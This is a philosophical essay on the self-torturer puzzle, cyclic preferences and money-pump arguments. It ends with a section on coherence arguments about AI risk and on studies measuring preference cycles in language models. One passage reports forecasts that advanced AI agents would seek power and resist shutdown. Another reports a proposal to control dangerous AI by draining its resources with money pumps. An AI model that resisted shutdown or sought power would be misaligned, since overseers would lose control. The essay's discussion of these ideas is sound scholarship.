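In a 2016 blog post, *Do we have Vague Projects?*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague, because we always care about having less of it. He says much the same about the other examples. A writer wants to improve her book and to spend less time on it, and she trades one against the other. Someone who hopes for a restful night wants more rest rather than less, so a lost minute may matter even if the night still counts as restful. The shepherd wants to find his way, which he can do if he notices the stones, whether or not they count as a cairn. Chappell allows one possible exception, a child on a first flight who longs to be completely inside a cloud and cares about clouds as such.

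His argument about pain is convincing. If every step adds a little pain, we also have less reason to posit a kind of irrationality that can't be found in any single act. But it doesn't follow that Barry should refuse the injection. He can agree that it will add to his pain and still think $100,000 is worth it, and he might think so at every level of pain.

### Terrible, good and great

Andreou accepts the self-torturer's preference for each next step and looks for the fault in where he ends up. In a review of her book *Choosing Well*, Adler (2025) describes the standard model, on which preferences are rational if and only if they are transitive and complete. Completeness means that a person can rank any two options, even if only as a tie. Andreou rejects this model. In a summary of the book, she warns that ignoring small things can lead to disaster, because big things are made up of small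 ones.

Quinn's argument for resolute choice assumes that rational choice never foreseeably leaves a person with something that serves his preferences worse than what he started with. Andreou thinks Quinn is not entitled to this assumption, because anyone who accepts the self-torturer's preferences must sometimes let him settle for an option he likes less than another available one. In a passage that Thoma quotes, Andreou says it then seems ad hoc to forbid him to settle for an option he likes less than his starting point.

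Ending up with something one likes less than what one started with can be harmless. Suppose someone finds five cups of tea delicious. She prefers the second to the first, the third to the second, and so on, but she also prefers the first to the fifth. If she starts with the first cup and keeps swapping for the next, she ends up with a cup she likes less than the first. But it is still delicious, and whichever cup she kept, she would have preferred another. So ending up worse off than one began can't be a fault in itself, and something else must be wrong with stopping at 1,000.

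In the chapter *Instrumental Rationality Revamped*, Andreou (2023) distinguishes two kinds of response to options. Preferences are relational, because they compare one option with another. Other responses judge an option in its own right, placing it in an appraisal category such as "terrible", "good" or "great". On the usual view, instrumental rationality means serving one's preferences. Andreou adds that a person shouldn't end up in a lower appraisal category than he could have had. The self-torturer's preferences form a cycle, but his appraisal categories are ordered from terrible to good to great. He should therefore stop while the settings are still great, even though he will prefer the next one.

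He can easily miss the decline because the categories have vague boundaries. Suppose he would call setting 200 great, 400 good, 600 poor and 900 terrible. No single step takes him from a clearly great setting to a merely good one. Thoma points out that if there were such a step, he would presumably prefer not to take it. So at every step his categories give him no clear reason to stop, while his preference gives him a reason to go on. This is why Andreou applies her requirement to whole series of choices.

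Barry's single injection doesn't clearly move him to a lower category, so only his preference counts, and he may take the money. Andreou can therefore satisfy Non-Segmentation without appealing to vague projects. She also has a better answer for the self-torturer who has gone too far, because at setting 700 he can still avoid the terrible settings ahead.

### A single step from the optimum

Budolfson replies that the standard theory can explain the categories too. If the value of the settings rises to an optimum and then falls, the great settings are those near the optimum. People's use of categories is then no evidence that cyclic preferences are rational.

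But Budolfson also describes a purer version of Barry's choice that seems to count against the standard theory. A technician starts the self-torturer exactly at the optimum and offers him $10,000 to go up one setting. The self-torturer knows that his current setting is the best by his own values and that he will never get another offer. It may still seem reasonable for him to accept, because the money seems significant and the extra pain doesn't. To explain this, Budolfson suggests that it is rational to prefer one option to another if it is significantly better in some respect and not significantly worse in any. On this principle, cyclic preferences could be rational even if the settings had a transitive order from best to worst.

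The case is weaker than it looks, because at the optimum the next bit of pain is, by definition, at least as bad for him as the next $10,000 is good. In the invented example from the last section, where the optimum was 156, the money from the next step makes him better off by about 3.997 and the pain makes him worse off by 4. If that much pain is insignificant, so is the money. Anyone who still feels that he should obviously take the offer is probably not imagining a man at his optimum. Barry's case is more persuasive because it doesn't include the stipulation that he is at his optimum, but this also means defenders of the standard theory can say that he hasn't reached it yet.

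Budolfson sees a further difficulty for Andreou, who holds that rationality advises against choosing an option when a better one is available. If she grants that the optimum is better than the next setting, it is hard to see how she can allow the self-torturer to prefer the next setting. Andreou argues in her book that the two claims are compatible. Budolfson asks whether she would base the preference on his principle about significant effects or on something else.

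Budolfson also doubts that every setting in the top category is a rational place to stop. The self-torturer learns only gradually what it is like to live with the pain and the money, so he may already be in the top category without being in a position to know it. Budolfson thinks it could be irrational to stop so early, while things are still getting better. This seems right, but Andreou could accept it by adding that the self-torturer needs good reason to believe he has reached the top category before he stops.

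### Doing without the categories

Tenenbaum's *The Categorial and the Relational in Rational Choice* (2024) examines whether appraisal categories can play the role Andreou gives them when preferences are cyclic, as the self-torturer's are. Thoma argues that the self-torturer may not need categories. Andreou claims that without them, every setting in the circle would be equally permissible. Thoma answers with a rule that the political scientist Nicholas Miller introduced in 1980 and that uses only preferences.

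Option A covers option B if the person prefers A to B and also prefers A to everything B beats. The rule is never to choose a covered option. An invented dial with five settings shows how this works.

| Setting | He prefers it to |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | 0, 1 and 4 |
| 3 | 0 and 2 |
| 4 | 3 |

He prefers each setting to the one before it, but he prefers 0 to 4, so his preferences are cyclic. Setting 1 covers setting 4, because he prefers 1 both to 4 and to 3, the only setting he likes less than 4. Setting 1 also covers setting 0, for a similar reason. Nothing covers 1, 2 or 3, so he may stop at any of these. If someone offers him only the step from 3 to 4, he has just two options and should take 4, the one he prefers. The rule therefore also satisfies Non-Segmentation, provided he applies it to the whole series when he faces one.

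Thoma thinks that the rule and Andreou's categories give conflicting advice only if a person's preferences and categories don't fit together, for example if she prefers an option she finds merely okay to one she finds great. Such a person has probably made a mistake. Andreou's view still gives the more natural explanation of what is wrong with stopping at 1,000. The self-torturer would complain there that his life is terrible, not that another setting covers the one he chose.

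But Thoma doesn't think that preferences or categories are the ultimate standard. People usually arrive at both by considering what is good and bad about each option, and they can weigh these things wrongly. A self-torturer may misjudge how much the pain matters to him when he calls setting 300 great, just as he may when he prefers 301.

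## When a trader exploits the cycle, and what follows for AI agents

The self-torturer can't turn the dial back, so nobody can take him through the cycle twice. But suppose a trader could return him to 0. When the self-torturer reaches 1,000, the trader asks for the whole $10 million plus $100 of his savings. The self-torturer pays and returns to 0 with $100 less than he started with. If his preferences haven't changed, he will accept the first $10,000 again the following week.

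This is the standard money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that it works on someone who judges each trade as if it were the only one. A person who knows the trader's whole scheme can use backward induction, working out what he would do at the last offer, then at the offer before it given that prediction, and so on back to the present.

### An agent with foresight

For example, an agent might prefer the higher of two settings for the money when they are up to 100 apart, and the lower one because of the pain when they are further apart. It would then prefer 101 to 100, 100 to 0, and 0 to 101.

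Suppose the agent is at 101. The trader will offer to move it to 0, then from 0 to 100, and then from 100 back to 101 for a fee of $100, which is too small to change any of its preferences. Without foresight, the agent accepts all three offers and ends up at 101 with $100 less. With foresight, it sees that it would accept the last offer, so moving to 100 would mean ending up at 101 minus the fee. It prefers 0 to that, so it moves to 0, stays there, and pays nothing.

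Foresight also stops the agent on Quinn's device if turning down one step ends the series. From any setting between 900 and 999, it would go on to 1,000, because 1,000 is at most 100 higher. At 899 it would stop, because going on would take it to 1,000, which is 101 higher. From any setting between 799 and 898, it would go on, knowing it would stop at 899. The stopping points are therefore 101 apart: 1,000, 899, 798, and so on down to 91. Starting from 0, the agent goes to 91 and stops.

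How much pain the agent accepts depends on settings it will never get near, which is a strange basis for a choice that may look sensible. If the dial went up to 1,050, the agent would stop at 40. If it went up to 1,009, the agent would stop at 100, and with one more setting it would refuse the first step.

In Quinn's own case, the self-torturer can refuse one week and take up the offer later, so foresight helps much less. Suppose the offers end after 1,000 weeks. In the last week the agent will turn the dial, because it prefers the higher of two neighbouring settings. Refusing in the week before would therefore only mean finishing one setting lower, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. So the agent turns the dial every time and finishes at 1,000. It foresaw this from the start, and it likes 1,000 less than 0.

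### Paying to stay put

Gustafsson describes an Upfront Money Pump that works on agents with foresight. The agent is at 101 again. The trader has three offers, and trading ends as soon as the agent accepts one.

| Offer | If it accepts, it gets | If it refuses, it will end up with |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $100 to stay at 101 | 101 minus $100 | 100 |
| Move to 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Move to 0 | 0 | 101 |

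The table is easiest to read from the bottom. The agent would accept a move to 0, because it prefers 0 to 101. Since it knows this, it would accept an earlier move to 100, because it prefers 100 to 0. Since it knows that too, it pays $100 to stay at 101, because it prefers 101 to 100 even after the fee. It could have stayed at 101 for free by refusing all three offers, but it can't count on itself to refuse them.

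Backward induction often requires an agent to trust that it will choose rationally later, even at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally. The Upfront Money Pump avoids this problem because each choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading, so the agent only has to trust itself at points it could reach by choosing rationally. With a longer series of offers, Gustafsson gets the total payment above $1,000,000, provided that adding the same small sum to every option doesn't change the agent's preferences among them.

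The argument assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available. Defenders of resolute choice reject this assumption because they think an earlier plan can also matter. A resolute agent could plan to refuse all three offers and then do so, even though it would prefer to accept the move to 0 when the time came. Gustafsson replies that spelling out the resolute approach in detail reveals the problems with this response.

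He also rejects a related escape, in which the agent treats "101 minus $100, when I could have had 101 for free" as a different and worse outcome than 101 minus $100. If agents could draw such distinctions without limit, any series of choices could count as rational. He therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference, and he thinks it is irrational to care about this one.

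The money pump is a good reply to someone who wants to keep cyclic preferences and always act on them. It has less force against Quinn, who already accepts that a rational person will sometimes act against a preference. The pump can't show that he is wrong, because it assumes that earlier plans don't matter. Andreou's appraisal categories protect less against the pump than a plan does, since a $100 fee needn't move anyone into a lower category.

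The invented agent draws a sharp line between differences of 100 and 101 settings, but Quinn says the self-torturer can't find any such line. Gustafsson extends the pump to cycles of any length, and the longer version doesn't need such a line. On Quinn's circle, the self-torturer starts at 0, and the trader first asks him to pay to stay there. If he refuses, the trader offers him setting 1,000, then 999, and so on down to 1.

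At the last offer he would take 1, because he prefers it to 0. At the offer before, he would take 2, because he prefers it to 1, and so on back to 1,000. So unless he pays at the outset, he will choose 1,000, a lifetime of agony. He would pay a great deal to avoid that, even though he could have stayed at 0 for free. The argument uses only his preferences between neighbouring settings and between 0 and 1,000, all of which Quinn accepts.

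A real person would hardly trust a chain of a thousand predictions about himself. But Gustafsson doesn't need such situations to be likely. He thinks preferences are irrational if there is any possible situation in which they would force someone to pay for what he could have kept for free. Whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on whom he happens to meet. We can't infer from this claim about rationality what preferences any actual agent will have.

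### The forecast about advanced AI

Some writers on AI safety predict that sufficiently advanced AI agents will satisfy the axioms of expected utility. They argue that an agent that violates the axioms can be exploited, and that sufficiently advanced agents won't let themselves be exploited. Many add that such agents would probably seek power and resources and resist being shut down. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, argues that nobody has proved that violating the axioms makes an agent exploitable, a claim he traces to a 2007 paper by Omohundro.

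The theorems usually cited for this claim don't establish it. All that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies about an agent that violates their axioms is that it can't be represented as maximising expected utility. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and complete. Money-pump arguments are meant to establish the claim instead, but Thornley stresses that they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false.

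Thornley's main target is completeness, the ability to rank any two options. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg came with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because the dollar would decide the choice for someone who was indifferent. A trader might get a person with such a gap to lose a dollar by swapping the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. But the person can protect himself by never choosing anything he likes less than an option he has already turned down. Thornley proves that if the person's preferences are transitive and he knows what offers are coming, this policy never makes him act against a preference.

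In Quinn's case, which concerns transitivity, the same policy would save the invented agent from the Upfront Money Pump. After refusing to pay $100 to stay at 101, the agent couldn't move to 100, which it likes less, and after refusing 100, it couldn't move to 0. The drawback is that it would then stay at 101 while preferring 0, as a resolute agent would. So an agent with a cycle has to act against one of its preferences, unlike an agent with gaps, which can avoid exploitation without giving anything up.

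Even so, one of Thornley's points applies to both. Gustafsson assumes that unavailable options are irrelevant to what it is rational to choose. Anyone forecasting how AI agents will behave has to assume that such options won't affect what the agents actually choose. The second assumption would be false of an advanced agent that followed a policy like Thornley's or kept to its plans as Quinn recommends.

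In a long argument in the comments, one critic called the post's title plainly wrong, since the theorems exist and bear on whether agents are coherent. He found completeness a reasonable requirement and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system without it. He also doubted that the writers Thornley quotes believe anything as strong as the claim he took Thornley to be disputing. He argued that an extremely capable AI could violate the axioms in some tiny matter that never comes up. Its preferences would then have no exact utility function, but this would hardly affect the case for worrying about it. Thornley answered that he was disputing a weaker claim, that every agent that violates the axioms will, in at least one situation, choose a strategy worse than some alternative.

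Another participant in the wider debate finds money pumps convincing as engineering arguments about what preferences an agent needs to survive among others who would exploit it, but not as norms. Someone replied that a hostile environment may have made humans partly coherent, but that it isn't obvious AI systems will face the same pressure. Cycles can also waste resources without a trader. An agent that would rather be near apples than bananas, bananas than carrots, and carrots than apples might walk between them forever. But such an agent would be a weak competitor, and so less of a worry.

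Another question is why an incoherent agent should want to become more coherent. One writer takes the case of someone who pays a penny to swap mushroom pizza for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom. She has lost a penny, but by her own preferences each swap was an improvement. Why should she change her preferences because of the loss and ignore the improvements? The writer observes that people do seem to become more coherent over time, but wants an argument that also covers minds very unlike ours.

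The engineering view offers a partial answer, because the pressure to change can come from someone other than the agent. If a company's purchasing agent keeps paying for trades that return it to where it started, the company has a reason to retrain it, whatever the agent prefers. The strength of that reason depends on how often these cycles cost the company money.

### Cycles in language models

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024) that large language models are bound to have cyclic preferences because of how they work. A language model gives each possible next word a probability. Suppose a model gives probabilities to different rankings of three actions, with 40 percent for ABC and 20 percent each for BCA, CAB and CBA. If someone asks it about each pair in a separate prompt, it ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, each with a probability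 of 60 percent. A model that always gives its most likely answer then has cyclic preferences, although each of the four rankings is transitive.

Goldstein granted that a model might avoid being exploited this way within a single conversation. He also suggested that people might control dangerous AI systems by using money pumps to drain their resources. His example shows how a model can have cyclic preferences, but not how often models do.

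Later studies measured how often language models' preferences form cycles. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They presented each pair in both orders, then looked for cycles in random sets of three outcomes. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of such sets, while the rate for the largest models was below 1 percent. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), a study of GPT-5.1's views on education, found 22 cycles in 10,000 sets. Rates can be higher when models judge long answers to questions. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), they ranged from 4.7 percent for GPT-4o to 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5.

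*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), a study Goldstein helped supervise, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of the weaker models tended to pick the option in a certain position, which also produces cycles. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions. For a set of professional tasks it was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with the 13 models left.

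So cycles among three random options are rare in capable models. But this is weak evidence about whether a model has preferences like the self-torturer's, because finding a cycle made of small steps requires testing small steps. The invented agent's preferences among three random settings out of the 1,001 form a cycle only 2.6 percent of the time. If the agent preferred the higher of two settings only when they were at most 50 apart, the rate would be 0.7 percent, yet the Upfront Money Pump would work on it just as well.

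Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, came closest to doing so. They took 100 statements from the set Mazeika and colleagues used and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Sixteen model configurations chose between each version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A more desirable version should never win less often against the same fixed statement. This held for only 59.5 percent of the seven-version series on average, and for 80.1 percent with the best model. Yet when the models compared two versions of a statement directly, they picked the more desirable one 97.3 percent of the time.

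The test is strict, since a fall in win rate from 50 to 48 percent counts as a failure. Win rates mostly rose. Larger models weren't reliably better. With reasoning turned off, the standard GPT-5.4 scored 41.3 percent and the smaller Mini version scored 54.1. Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 versions, with the smallest going from 25.3 to 58.2 percent, but lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's score from 79.5 to 70.7.

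Other results suggest that averaging can hide inconsistency. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using 12 sets of short stories for each model. The choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles in 36 of the 60 cases when the model had to favour the higher-ranked violation at least half the time, but in only 8 when it had to do so at least 90 percent of the time. Reversing the order of the two stories changed the ranking, or where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five models seemed to have a clear and very similar ranking. For three of those four, this ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets.

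If one ranking doesn't fit, a model might be switching between several, like the professor in Regenwetter and colleagues' example whose preferred meeting place changes from day to day. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on four kinds of comparison and found that one ranking plus random noise could almost never explain the inconsistencies. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better. But Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of their 60 cases fitted any mixture. These findings are compatible, because a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without fitting them exactly.

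A model with such cycles has the self-torturer's basic problem. No single set of utilities can represent all its choices, and a trader might be able to exploit it. Wang and colleagues argue that this is true whether the cycles come from inconsistent values or from a habit of picking the first option. But the source of the cycles matters a great deal for Quinn's argument, because his defence depends on there being a good reason for each preference, and the order in which options are listed isn't a good reason to change one's mind about a moral violation.

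The self-torturer also keeps the same preferences throughout and remembers how he got to each setting. In these experiments, the models mostly answered separate questions about pairs, and none was offered a series of trades that it knew about in advance. The results therefore don't show whether a model would pay to go in a circle, look ahead and refuse, or keep to a plan.
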